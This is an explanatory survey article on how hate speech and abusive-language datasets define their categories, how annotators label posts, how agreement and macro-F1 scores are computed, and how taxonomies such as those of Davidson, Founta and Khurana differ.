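# Taxonomies of abusive and hateful online content: how the categories are defined and how they differ across datasets

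## How a definition of hate becomes a labelled dataset

Hate speech detection is the branch of language technology that identifies hateful posts online. It depends on labelled datasets, which are collections of posts that people have sorted into categories such as "hateful" or "offensive". Abusive language is the umbrella term for insulting, threatening, harassing or hateful text. Hate speech is abuse aimed at a group, or at a person as a member of a group, but researchers dispute its exact boundary. Anyone who builds a dataset has to choose a boundary, and dataset makers have chosen many different ones.

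### Why researchers label posts

Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, examined 63 public datasets and gave three uses for reliable abuse detection. Social scientists want to measure how common abuse is and understand what drives it, platforms want to remove posts that break their rules, and support services want to find the people under attack. Moderators cannot keep up by reading posts by hand. According to a 2020 report they cite, Facebook had more than 15,000 moderators, and the report's author thought the company needed 30,000.

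The simplest way to detect hate automatically is to use a list of forbidden words. In *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science*, Srba, Lenzini and colleagues (2021) explain that this falls short because people use some slurs in a friendly way, and some hate contains no slur. Machine learning uses labelled examples instead. People label a large set of posts, and a program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The resulting classifier can then sort new posts, but it learns to look for whatever the labellers took hate to be. Language models can now sort posts from a written instruction, without such training, but researchers still need labelled posts to check the results.

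*HatePRISM* (2025) finds no consensus among legislators, platforms and researchers on how to define hate, so labellers have no agreed definition to work from. Many computer scientists follow the United Nations' wording, which covers any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, on the basis of who they are. Legal treatments tend to emphasise incitement to violence or crime and give less weight to milder discriminatory talk, as Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) point out in *xList-Hate*.

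The scholarly definitions collected in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) also differ. Mandl and colleagues (2021) include ascribing a defect to people because of their group, and give "all poor people are stupid" as an example. Warner and Hirschberg (2012) refer to abuse targeting characteristics "such as" ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Their list does not mention poverty, though "such as" leaves it open.

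### Definition, taxonomy and label scheme

A definition states what a text must do, and to whom, to count as hate. A taxonomy is a set of defined categories and the relations between them. For example, it may classify hate speech as a kind of abusive language, and threats as a kind of hate speech. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) describes taxonomies as frameworks that sort content by target, type or intent. A label scheme is the set of labels that annotators (the people who read and label the posts) can give, and how those labels are arranged.

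Researchers who reuse a dataset can take their definition of hate from another source and change the label scheme. HateXplain (2021) is a dataset of posts from Twitter and from Gab, a lightly moderated social network, with three labels: hate speech, offensive and normal. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, used it to test classifiers but could not confirm its exact definition of hate. They borrowed one from Davidson and colleagues (2017), whose three classes HateXplain had adopted. For a yes-or-no test, they then merged "offensive" and "normal" into "non-hate" without changing the annotators' judgements.

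### One post, from definition to gold label

Take an invented post: "Pensioners shouldn't be on the road. Slow and useless, the lot of them."

The definition has to settle whether age counts. Paschalides and colleagues set out four datasets' definitions side by side, and the post fares differently under each:

- HateCheck (2021), a suite of constructed test sentences, names age among its protected characteristics, the attributes on which an attack must rest to count as hate. The post qualifies if it amounts to abuse.
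- The Measuring Hate Speech corpus (2020), or MHS, requires hostility driven by prejudice against "innate characteristics". Readers may differ on whether old age is one.
- The Dynamically Generated Hate dataset (2021), or Dynamic, covers vulnerable, marginalised or discriminated-against groups. The examples in the comparison run from ethnicity to class without mentioning age, so someone must judge whether pensioners belong.
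- The definition borrowed for HateXplain asks only for a social group, and pensioners are one.

The next step is to write annotation guidelines, the instructions for applying the labels. Vidgen and Derczynski observe that turning a concept into instructions always introduces "shortcuts, imperfect rules and simplifications". For this post, the guidelines might specify whether "useless" is an insult or a judgement of someone's driving, and whether a joking tone excuses it. Davidson and colleagues told their annotators to distinguish hateful words from actual hate, but some teams leave such questions open. Annotators for a Portuguese dataset were asked whether tweets contained hate speech "according to your opinion". Two teams could therefore start from the same definition and produce incompatible datasets.

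The makers must also choose which posts to label. Abuse probably makes up less than 1% of ordinary online traffic, depending on the community, yet Vidgen and Derczynski found that it made up 36.7% of the average dataset. Makers raise the share by searching for keywords, or by collecting from pages and accounts where they expect hate. It is easy to overlook that the choice of search terms also affects which categories the dataset covers. If a team searches only for ethnic slurs, the post about pensioners won't enter the dataset, even if the definition covers age. Dynamic and HateCheck don't rely on a search. People wrote the texts specifically for these datasets, in Dynamic's case to fool a classifier, so the content depends on the writers' idea of hate.

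Suppose that one of three annotators marks a post as hate, one as offensive and one as normal. The dataset's makers have to combine these answers into a gold label, the single label that they keep for the text. No label has a majority, and HateXplain excludes such posts. If the makers had merged "offensive" with "normal" before counting, the same answers would have made the post non-hate by two votes to one. If they had instead merged "offensive" with "hate" into a single "abusive" label, the post would have been abusive by the same margin. Excluding posts that split the annotators also has a drawback, since these are often the ones that test a definition.

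Some datasets come from a platform with its moderators' decisions attached, so researchers skip this step. They then have to adopt the platform's definition along with its labels, as Srba and colleagues note.

Before relying on the labels, makers usually check how far the annotators agree. Raw percentages flatter them, because two people who mark few posts as hateful will agree on most posts by luck. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 posts and each marks 20 as hateful. Twelve of those are the same posts, and 72 posts are ones that both consider harmless, so they agree on 84. Two people marking 20 posts each at random would be expected to agree on a share of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, the usual chance-corrected measure, divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

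κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Related measures handle more annotators or missing answers. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that weighted measures may suit many annotation tasks better. With weights, confusing "hate" with "offensive" can count for less than confusing "hate" with "normal". They add that weights make the result even harder to interpret.

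A low kappa may come from careless annotators, vague guidelines, or a category that sensible people read differently, and the cause can't be identified from the number alone. Vidgen and Derczynski treat low agreement on abuse as an opportunity for research as much as a fault, because they argue that readers construct agreement about abuse between them rather than simply discovering a true label.

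### From gold label to test score

The makers split the labelled posts into one set for training the classifier and another for testing it, and the two must not overlap. The Dynamic dataset contains many pairs in which an annotator changed a word or two of an existing text so that its label flipped. Paschalides and colleagues removed 14.7% of Dynamic's training texts because they were linked to texts held back for validation or testing.

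In training, the classifier learns whatever predicts the gold label, whether or not it makes sense. If nearly every training post that mentions pensioners is hateful, the classifier may flag "My mother is a pensioner". Girón and colleagues cite analyses showing that trained classifiers rely too heavily on single keywords.

Now suppose that the classifier sorts 100 test posts, 20 of them hateful according to the gold labels:

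| | Gold label: hateful | Gold label: not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: hateful | 15 | 10 |
| Classifier: not hateful | 5 | 70 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flagged, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Here it is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. The same calculations for the harmless posts give a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.875 and an F1 of 0.90. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all the classes, here 0.78.

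Researchers favour macro-F1 because hateful posts are usually the minority. A classifier that labelled every post harmless would be right about 80 of these 100 posts, but its F1 for hate would be zero and its macro-F1 only 0.44. Flagging every post as hateful can also score well if most of the dataset is hateful. Vidgen and Derczynski point out that when 70% of posts are hateful, this approach reaches 70% precision and 100% recall.

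*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that macro-F1 still depends on how common each class is, although people often choose it to treat all classes equally. If the classifier above made errors at the same rates on 8,000 posts of which only 80 were hateful, a share closer to that in ordinary traffic, it would catch 60 of the 80 but also flag 990 harmless posts. Its precision on hate would fall from 0.60 to about 0.06 and its macro-F1 from 0.78 to 0.52.

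A second formula, also called macro F1, averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them. It gives almost the same result on the 100 posts, but 0.64 instead of 0.52 on the 8,000. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that this formula can give misleadingly high scores to classifiers that heavily favour one class, and recommended the plain average of F1 scores.

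The choice of categories affects even this last step. Calling an offensive post "normal" counts as an error in a three-label test but not in a hate-or-not test. The score also measures only agreement with one set of gold labels. Paschalides and colleagues found that classifiers lost up to 54 points of macro-F1 (on a scale of 100) when tested on datasets other than the one they were trained on. They caution that language, sampling and annotation also differ between datasets, so the loss cannot be attributed to definitions alone.

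### Ideal types against shared frameworks

Researchers disagree about whether this variety is a defect. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) say they think it is natural and unavoidable. They surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages. Most of the material came from the Hate Speech Dataset Catalogue, a community list of 124 papers that has little from after 2023. They therefore also searched Google Scholar in early 2025 for papers from 2023 onward, using terms such as "hateful", "offensive" and "harassment", and looked at the first three pages of results for each search. They left out "racism" and "sexism" as search terms to avoid biasing the sample towards particular kinds of hate. The English keywords and the three-page limit probably made them miss some work in other languages.

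For each dataset they recorded the stated or implied goal, the definition, the source of the posts and how annotation was handled. Thirty-nine datasets were meant to support automation or model building, 34 to open new directions or serve neglected languages, and 20 to provide a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems.

Wang and colleagues base their explanation on the German sociologist Max Weber's concept of an ideal type, a simplified picture that an observer builds to make sense of a messy phenomenon. It is neither an average of the cases nor a model of how things should be. The observer emphasizes the features they think are important, so the picture depends on their values and background. Wang and colleagues argue that every dataset rests on such a picture of hate. A team that pictures hate as slurs, for example, will miss antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often use coded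 claims about global control. On this view, no set of categories can capture everything, so dataset makers should document their assumptions instead of seeking a complete definition.

They also use Weber's four types of social action to interpret the posts themselves. The invented post about pensioners could be a calculated move in a campaign for driving tests at 70, an expression of sincere belief, an outburst after a near miss, or a habitual joke that nobody in the writer's circle questions. Because the wording is the same in all four cases, an annotator who sees only the text has to guess which type it is.

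Poletto and colleagues (2021), whose earlier survey Wang and colleagues consider closest to their own, drew the opposite conclusion. They reviewed 64 resources and found that teams used definitions made for the purpose at hand, with little thought for whether anyone could use the results together. They called for common benchmarks and a shared taxonomy that shows how the overlapping concepts relate. Wang and colleagues reply that frameworks and evaluations should fit each dataset's purpose.

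Both sides want dataset makers to explain their categories, but they disagree about the drawbacks of a common standard. A charity for older people needs a dataset that covers age, and it would learn little about the classifier it wants to use from a shared benchmark that ignored age. But if every team defines the categories differently, a macro-F1 of 0.80 on one dataset and 0.70 on another do not show which classifier is better. The 2025 survey cannot settle the disagreement because it did not measure annotation quality or classifier performance on the data, though it does show that practice varies widely. Even so, 71 of its 135 datasets adopt an earlier definition, so dataset makers already often reuse definitions, at least nominally.

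## How hate speech, abusive, offensive, toxic and uncivil language are told apart

Dataset makers who reuse a definition usually keep its name, and researchers use the common names in conflicting ways. Balayn, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Identification of Harmful, Aggressive, Abusive, and Offensive Language on the Web*, collected 219 computer science papers and compared their terms with definitions drawn mainly from psychology. They found ambiguous usage in 58% of the papers. For example, nineteen teams that wrote about cyberbullying had studied aggression in general.

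### What the umbrella terms cover

Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments*, gathered definitions from 23 papers in computational linguistics and the social sciences. Definitions of toxicity mostly concern a comment's effect on the conversation. Jigsaw, a Google unit that ran two competitions in detecting toxic comments, counts a comment as toxic if it is likely to make someone leave the discussion. Definitions of offensive language tend to focus on the wording. At SemEval 2019, a language technology competition, the term covered insults, threats and untargeted swearing. Incivility, a term that rarely appears in the computational papers, is a breach of the norms of discussion. Social scientists have extended it to include eye-rolling, exaggeration and accusations of lying.

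"Abusive" is perhaps the least settled of the four. Vidgen and Derczynski use it as the umbrella term. In 2018, the organisers of GermEval, a series of German-language competitions, defined abuse much more narrowly, as ascribing to someone a social identity that most of society looks down on and treating them as a typical member of that group. This is close to many definitions of hate speech. Balayn and colleagues, who tried to reconcile the terms, reserve "abusive" for a style of language with no specified target.

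The invented comment "Only an idiot would believe the council's figures" is offensive by the SemEval definition because it contains an insult. It is uncivil because it is name-calling, and toxic if it would make somebody leave the discussion. But it isn't abusive in GermEval's 2018 sense, because it doesn't ascribe a social identity to anyone.

The papers also disagree about which term contains which. Pachinger and colleagues recorded each case where a paper treated two terms as synonyms or one as a subset of another. The table gives six of these cases, two of them from GermEval competitions. Wiegand and colleagues organised the first competition and also published separately in 2019. Fortuna and colleagues had compared the classes of six datasets and found many names for equivalent concepts, and Risch and colleagues had written code to merge 43 datasets. A survey by Poletto and colleagues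 called for a shared taxonomy.

| Work | How the terms relate |
|---|---|
| GermEval 2018 | Abusive language is one kind of offensive language |
| Wiegand and colleagues (2019) | Abusive and offensive language are the same |
| Fortuna and colleagues (2020) | Toxic and abusive language are kinds of offensive language |
| Risch and colleagues (2021) | Offensive, abusive and uncivil language are kinds of toxic language |
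| Poletto and colleagues (2021) | Toxic and abusive language are the same, but some offensive language is not toxic |
| GermEval 2021 | Toxic language is a kind of uncivil language |

Fortuna and Risch can both be right only if "toxic" and "offensive" mean the same thing, but Poletto uses the two terms differently. The first two rows also conflict, although Wiegand was the first author of both works.

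The position of hate speech in these taxonomies also varies. Most researchers treat it as a narrow category within a wider one. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), for instance, toxicity comprises hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) instead treats hate speech as the wider category, which includes abusive language, offensive language and cyberbullying.

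Some of these contradictions may just reflect loose writing. Pachinger and colleagues took one relation from a remark, in a discussion of a classifier's errors, that "clearly abusive words" can be classified as toxic. Whoever wrote that may not have had a taxonomy in mind. Still, a researcher who wants to combine two datasets can't assume that "toxic" means the same thing in both, and has to read the guidelines for each.

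### Cyberbullying, harassment, personal attacks and trolling

Some narrower terms depend on facts that the wording of a post may not reveal. Psychologists define bullying as repeated intimidation by someone with more power than the victim. Telling a classmate "Nobody wants you on the team" is an insult if one pupil does it once, but cyberbullying if several pupils send the message every day. An annotator who sees one message at a time cannot tell the difference. The victims of bullying are also more varied than the victims of discrimination. The psychological work that Balayn and colleagues cite mentions people who wear strange clothes or are socially withdrawn, and few definitions of hate speech would cover attacks on either group.

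Harassment also tends to target a particular person, but its definitions differ on whether it must be repeated. Balayn and colleagues classify it under cyberbullying, mainly because the term appears mostly in cyberbullying papers. Golbeck and colleagues (2017) included hate speech among the labels in their harassment dataset of 35,000 tweets, which makes harassment the wider term.

A personal attack targets an individual and need not mention a group. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) treated personal attacks as a separate category and collected human labels for more than 100,000 comments on English Wikipedia. "You write like a six-year-old" would be a personal attack but not hate speech, since it says nothing about a group. "Pensioners ruin every article they edit" might be hate speech, but on a strict reading it is not a personal attack because it doesn't single out an individual.

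Trolling differs from the other categories in its intent to disrupt. *Trawling for Trolling* (Hitkul, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) relabelled posts from earlier datasets, added insults from a Reddit forum, and sorted 12,490 texts into normal, profanity, trolling, derogatory and hate speech. It defined trolling as content meant to cause disruption, trigger conflict or insult for amusement. Annotators had to guess the intent from the text. Under the guidelines, for example, they were to label a single curse repeated many times as trolling, because the repetition suggests a wish to disrupt. Guessing the intent was often difficult. For half of the derogatory posts, a dissenting annotator had chosen trolling.

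Hitkul and colleagues separated these classes largely by severity. They put "you're so gay" under trolling and a call to kill gay people under hate speech. They also counted violent threats as hate speech, even when the threats had nothing to do with anyone's identity. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) likewise defines hate speech as an intense form of offensive language. Other researchers think the two differ in kind, and the boundary between them has caused more problems than any other.

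### The three classes of Davidson and colleagues

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, built their dataset to separate hate speech from offensive language. They defined hate speech as language that voices hatred of a particular group, or that is meant to demean, humiliate or insult the people in it. The definition includes threats and incitement but does not require them. Annotators chose between hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither.

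They thought that earlier researchers had confused hate with offence by defining hate too broadly and relying too much on single words. In one earlier study of racism against Black people, offensive words were the reason for 86% of the decisions to call a tweet racist. But people also use such words when quoting rap lyrics, and some African Americans use a reclaimed slur in everyday conversation. A system that treats all of this as hate speech wrongly labels many people as hateful, which is serious where hate speech is a crime.

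The researchers searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They found 33,458 users and downloaded their timelines, which held 85.4 million tweets. They then took a random sample of 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. At least three paid online workers labelled each tweet, and the researchers used the majority label, which left 24,802 labelled tweets.

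The workers labelled only 5% of the tweets as hate speech and 76% as offensive. (Other researchers give 6% and 77% for the same dataset.) They agreed unanimously on hate speech for just 1.3% of the tweets. So most of the tweets collected using a list of supposed hate terms were not ones that people considered hateful.

The imbalance makes classification harder. The best classifier reached an overall F1 of 0.90, but its precision on hate speech was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. It labeled only about 5% of the offensive tweets as hate speech. But in 1,000 tweets, roughly 760 are offensive and 50 are hateful, so it would wrongly flag about 38 offensive tweets as hate speech and correctly flag about 31 hateful ones.

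Davidson and colleagues defined hate speech but not offensive language, and annotators used the offensive label for content they disliked but did not regard as hate, including much of the sexism. The researchers noticed that annotators tended to see racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist terms as merely offensive, although the definition of hate speech does not exclude women as a group. They attributed this to social bias.

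Some later teams define the offensive class by its target. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) also sorts tweets into hate, offensive and neutral, but offensive means abusive, profane or insulting language that does not target a protected group. If sex is a protected characteristic, an annotator following this rule can't label an insult against women as offensive. The three annotators for *HateDay* (2024) worked under similarly strict guidelines and all agreed on 93.4% of tweets. But they labelled random tweets, most of them presumably harmless, so this figure is weak evidence of how well they separated hate from offence.

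Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, considered it too restrictive to make annotators choose between hateful and offensive. They had 3,000 of the Davidson tweets relabelled by annotators who could mark a tweet as hateful, offensive, both or neither. The share of hate labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, depending only on the order of the questions and how they were split across screens. These shares aren't comparable with the original 5%, because Kern and colleagues deliberately picked tweets with a mixture of earlier votes. But the range shows that the boundary depends partly on the design of the annotation form.

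HateXplain, which adopted Davidson's three classes, has the same difficulty. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined the 950 test posts on which HateXplain's annotators disagreed. On 405 of them (42.6%), the annotators split only between hate and offensive. Annotators had also highlighted the words behind their decisions, and their highlights overlapped about as much when they chose different labels as when they chose the same one. This suggests that they noticed the same things but set different thresholds for hate.

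Muhumuza and colleagues take their result as evidence that the border between hateful and offensive posts is the central problem. But in the other 57.4% of the disputed posts, at least one annotator had chosen "normal", so the border between offensive and normal posts is contested as well.

### How Founta and colleagues merged their labels

Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, complained that earlier teams had picked their labels without justifying them. They started with many labels and used the annotators' behaviour to decide which to keep. The initial labels were offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal, each with a definition compiled from earlier papers and dictionaries.

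In the first round, five annotators labelled each of 300 tweets. A third of these came from a "boosted" sample of strongly negative tweets with at least one offensive word. Annotators first chose between normal, spam and inappropriate. If they chose inappropriate, they could tick any number of the five finer labels. Normal received 53% of the judgements and spam 15%, which left little data on the finer labels. For the second round, the team kept only 88 tweets that annotators had agreed were inappropriate and collected 10 to 20 judgements on each. Agreement on the finer labels was poor.

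The team then measured how closely each pair of labels was related by comparing the number of votes each label received on each tweet, using cosine similarity and three correlation coefficients. Cosine similarity and correlation can give very different results. Suppose three tweets receive 4, 3 and 3 votes for one label and 3, 3 and 4 for another. The cosine similarity is 0.97 because both labels get many votes on all three tweets, but the Pearson correlation is −0.5 because the tweet with the most votes for one label doesn't have the most for the other.

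The labels "offensive" and "abusive" scored high on both measures in the second round, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 and a correlation of 0.32. "Abusive" and "hateful" had a cosine similarity of 0.62, but their correlation of 0.13 was not statistically significant. "Hateful" did not correlate significantly with any other label in either round. "Aggressive" was linked to "abusive" on some of the measures.

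On this basis the team made three decisions:

- They dropped cyberbullying, which annotators rarely chose and which single tweets could not show anyway, since it requires repetition.
- They merged offensive, abusive and aggressive. They tried each of the three words as the name for the new category, got similar results, and kept "abusive".
- They kept hateful separate. Annotators sometimes confused it with other labels, but it had no consistent partner, and its definition named the groups it covered.

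Founta and colleagues had the 300 tweets labelled again using the four remaining labels. At least four in five annotators agreed on almost 70% of the tweets, though Founta and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler task makes agreement easier. They then collected five judgements on each of 80,000 tweets. Of these judgements, 59% were normal, 22.5% spam, 11% abusive and 7.5% hateful.

The procedure gives a reason for each label, which most datasets lack. It is less clear whether it shows that "offensive" and "abusive" mean the same thing. Annotators could choose several labels for a tweet, so these two might occur together because many tweets are both offensive and abusive, even if the terms differ in meaning. The overlap may also come from the definitions, which both described strongly impolite, rude language and mentioned profanity. Balayn and colleagues cite this pair as too alike to distinguish.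 More distinct definitions might have led to different merges, and 88 tweets is a small sample on which to base a scheme for 80,000.

Founta's categories are also hard to match to those in Davidson's dataset. A tweet that curses the weather could be offensive in Davidson's dataset but abusive under Founta's definition, which includes profanity that shows intense emotion.

### Is hate speech a degree of offence?

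Founta and colleagues treated confusion between labels as a reason to merge them. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue in *Subjective Isms?* that merging the labels for hate and offence would be a mistake. They write about "isms" such as racism and sexism, meaning prejudice, stereotyping or discrimination based on a personal characteristic.

Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that offence is subjective, because only the reader knows how offended they are, but that stereotypes belong to a culture. People learn stereotypes from each other, and researchers can catalogue the ones in circulation even though many people who know a stereotype don't believe it. On this view, a post that contains such a stereotype is hate speech whether or not it upsets the reader. Researchers often conclude that sexism is subjective when annotators disagree about whether a post is sexist. Cercas Curry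 and colleagues object that this would make every annotator's answer equally valid, including that of someone who sees nothing wrong with a sexist post.

On this view, offensive language and hate speech can each occur without the other. Burning a national flag may outrage a citizen without stereotyping anyone. "Women need to be protected" presents women as weak, though it may offend few readers and some would take it as a compliment. The sexist tweets that Davidson's annotators labeled merely offensive would count as hate speech, and so would "you're so gay", which Hitkul and colleagues classed as trolling.

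Cercas Curry and colleagues give two reasons why annotators disagree. Some annotators report how offended they feel, while others lack the experience to recognise the prejudice. To support the second reason, the researchers cite a study in which white annotators were much less able than Black annotators to identify racism against Black people. They recommend labelling isms and offence separately, recruiting annotators with relevant experience, and letting annotators say when they lack it.

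They concede that it may be impossible to find the right annotators for every post, or even to know who they would be.

Recognising a stereotype in a post can also be harder than listing a culture's stereotypes. "My wife can't read a map" might be a remark about one person or a joke about women, and annotators who know the stereotype equally well could still disagree about which it is.

The opposite approach is to give up the categories and measure offensiveness on a single scale. Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021), in *Ruddit*, argue that categories such as "hateful" and "offensive" overlap, so annotators have to draw arbitrary lines between them. A scale avoids this and lets moderators deal with the worst posts first or set their own threshold. Annotators saw four Reddit comments at a time and picked the most and the least offensive. Each of the 6,000 comments received about 48 such judgements.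 A comment's score is the share of "most offensive" choices minus the share of "least offensive" ones, so a comment picked as most offensive 30 times and least offensive 6 times out of 48 scores (30 − 6) / 48 = 0.5.

When the team randomly split the judgements in half and scored the comments from each half, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.88. This is some evidence that offence isn't purely individual, at least among the American annotators in this study, who agreed a good deal about which comments were worse. Muhumuza and colleagues also recommend replacing the border between hate and offence with a graded scale of harm, such as 1 to 5, though they haven't tested one.

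A reliable scale of offensiveness may still measure the wrong thing for someone studying hate. A furious insult about a person's driving could score far above a polite claim that women are unfit to drive, so any threshold low enough to catch the claim would also catch the insult. How much this matters depends on how often people express prejudice politely.

Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, labelled 2,030 memes separately for incivility, meaning a rude or dismissive tone, and intolerance, meaning content such as prejudice, segregation or stereotyping that threatens pluralism. *It's Not Just Hate* (2022) had applied the same distinction to about 40,000 tweets. Of the memes, 31% were both uncivil and intolerant, 13% were only uncivil, 6% were only intolerant and 50% were neither. Tone is a useful clue, since 84% of the intolerant memes were also uncivil. But a filter that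 flagged all the uncivil memes and no others would miss the other 16% of intolerant memes, and 30% of the memes it flagged would not be intolerant.

The memes' existing hatefulness labels, which came from an earlier dataset, matched the intolerance labels in 89% of cases and the incivility labels in 80%, so in practice "hateful" had followed content more closely than tone. The memes were curated, and rude tone is only a rough stand-in for the offence that readers feel, but the figures are still a reason to ask about prejudice and offensiveness separately.

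The agreement figures give less support to the claim that prejudice is less subjective than incivility. The two expert annotators reached a kappa of 0.78 on intolerance and 0.77 on incivility, but kappa between each expert and a trained non-expert was only about 0.4 on both. Cercas Curry and colleagues could answer that the non-expert lacked the competence to recognise intolerance, but agreement fell about as much on incivility.

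## The elements of a hate speech definition

Teams that separate hate from offence still have to define hate, and many do so briefly or not at all. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 23 (17%) report no definition, 71 (53%) adopt an earlier one and 41 (30%) state their own. The survey also recorded whether each definition names a basis for the hate (such as religion or another group identity), subtypes (such as racism or threats) and an intent (such as inciting violence). A basis is the most common, appearing in 60% of the reported definitions. The survey's text gives 47% for subtypes and 36% for intent, but counting the datasets in its table gives the reverse. In that table, 22 of the 111 datasets with a definition cover all three features and 17 cover none.

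Such a count treats two definitions as alike if both name a basis, even if only one protects immigrants. Other researchers have therefore broken definitions into smaller parts, either to help people write new ones or to compare existing ones.

### Five choices for the writer of a definition

Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, offer no definition of their own. They assume only that hate speech is abuse connected to the target's real or presumed membership of a group. Drawing on law and social science, they then set out five choices for anyone writing a definition:

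- Which groups count as targets. A system built to support Belgian law would have to include groups that share a language, but a Dutch one would not.
- Whether dominant groups count, meaning groups whose members enjoy privilege and the general favour of society's institutions. A definition can include them, exclude them, or include them on stricter terms, for instance by counting only calls for violence against them.
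- Whether it matters who is speaking. People who reclaim a slur for their own group may be exempt, and a technology company's chief executive who belittles female engineers can do more harm than an ordinary user.
- How the text refers to the group. It must contain a stereotype, a group characteristic (which can simply be the group's name) or a slur.
- What the text could bring about. Most definitions include inciting violence or hatred, and some add inciting discrimination or insulting a group. The words only have to be liable to have this effect, so nobody needs to prove that they did.

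The fourth criterion is the only one that someone writing a definition can't relax. Khurana and colleagues give the example "They should lock you up!", which is threatening but isn't hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a minority, because nothing in the words connects the threat to that group. Adding a slur for the group would connect them. When annotators can see the rest of a conversation, evidence of the connection may come from an earlier message.

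This requirement can be met by implication. The same paper counts a call for a "white revolution" as hate speech, although the phrase contains no slur or stereotype and doesn't name the people under threat, on the reasoning that "white" implies a revolution against everyone else. Annotators then have to judge how much implication is enough, even though the criterion was meant to reduce this kind of guesswork.

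The fifth criterion also covers a wide range of severity, since "Throw tomatoes at them!" and a call to shoot people both incite violence. Khurana and colleagues suggest that guidelines should discuss examples of differing severity, because a definition alone doesn't set the threshold.

To show how the choices fit together, they turned Dutch criminal law into a definition and a series of questions. The annotator starts with a text that is already known to be abusive and stops at the first "no":

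1. Does the target belong to a group based on race, religion or philosophy of life, gender, hetero- or homosexuality, or physical or mental disability? Dominant groups count.
2. Does the text refer to that group through a stereotype, characteristic or slur?
3. Does it incite violence, hatred or discrimination, or insult the group?
4. If it only insults the group, is the basis something other than gender?

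The invented sentence "Women are hopeless drivers" passes the first three questions but fails the fourth, because Dutch law doesn't treat an insult based on gender as hate speech. "Disabled people are hopeless drivers" passes all four and qualifies as hate speech. "Employers should stop hiring women" also qualifies, because it incites discrimination and the fourth question therefore doesn't apply. Khurana and colleagues call the exclusion of gender debatable and consider the law's coverage of LGBTQ+ people rather limited. They kept both features because the task was to find posts that might break that law. For texts that qualify, the annotator also notes whether the speaker is a politician or an artist at work, and a judge can decide what difference this makes.

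*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) uses the same five criteria to build a much narrower definition. It covers only speech that targets people based on sexual orientation, excludes dominant groups as targets, and requires no more than an insult. An insult to heterosexual people would therefore be hate speech under the Dutch definition but not under this one.

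The writer of a definition can also leave a choice open on purpose. For researchers who want to learn which groups people regard as possible victims of hate, Khurana and colleagues suggest asking annotators whether the abuse is aimed at a group, without listing any groups, and then asking separately about the reference and the incitement. Separate questions let researchers tell whether an annotator rejected a post because of its target or its severity, which they couldn't tell from the single question "Is this hate speech?"

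Most existing definitions leave choices open without explanation. Khurana and colleagues checked the definitions of 20 English datasets against the criteria. All but two name the target groups, but only four restrict them to non-dominant groups, and 14 don't specify what kind of reference the text must contain. Thirteen mention some effect or consequence. None mentions the speaker, probably because researchers who collect posts often know nothing about the people who wrote them. A dataset may still contain only attacks on minorities even if its definition doesn't set that limit.

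### What existing definitions contain

In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher worked backwards from finished definitions to their parts. They collected 20 definitions: 13 from scholarly work published between 2000 and 2022, three from social media companies, one from the United Nations, one from the European Commission's code of conduct with technology companies, and two they generated with the chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini. They identified 14 elements in these definitions and arranged them in three layers.

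| Layer | Elements |
|---|---|
| Foundational | Form of communication; target; problematic content; addressed attributes |
| Extensive | Fuller accounts of the form, the target and the problematic content; a list of the addressed attributes |
| Accessory | Implications for society; implications for individuals; exceptions; implicit hate; examples; references to laws |

The first layer separates hate speech from offensive language. Three of its elements together describe offensive language: the form of communication, such as text or speech; the target, whoever the message is directed at; and the problematic content, whatever makes the message hostile. "The mayor is a fool" has all three. Hate speech also needs a fourth element, the addressed attributes, which connect the hostility to a characteristic that the target shares with a group, as in "The mayor is a fool, like every pensioner."

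The second layer adds detail to the first, for instance by specifying that the individual only has to be thought to belong to the group, or that the hostile content includes calls for exclusion. The third layer adds new information, such as that attacks on someone's opinions don't count. Melis and colleagues wrote one standard phrase for most of the elements so that they could assemble definitions that differ only in which elements they include, and use them to instruct language models.

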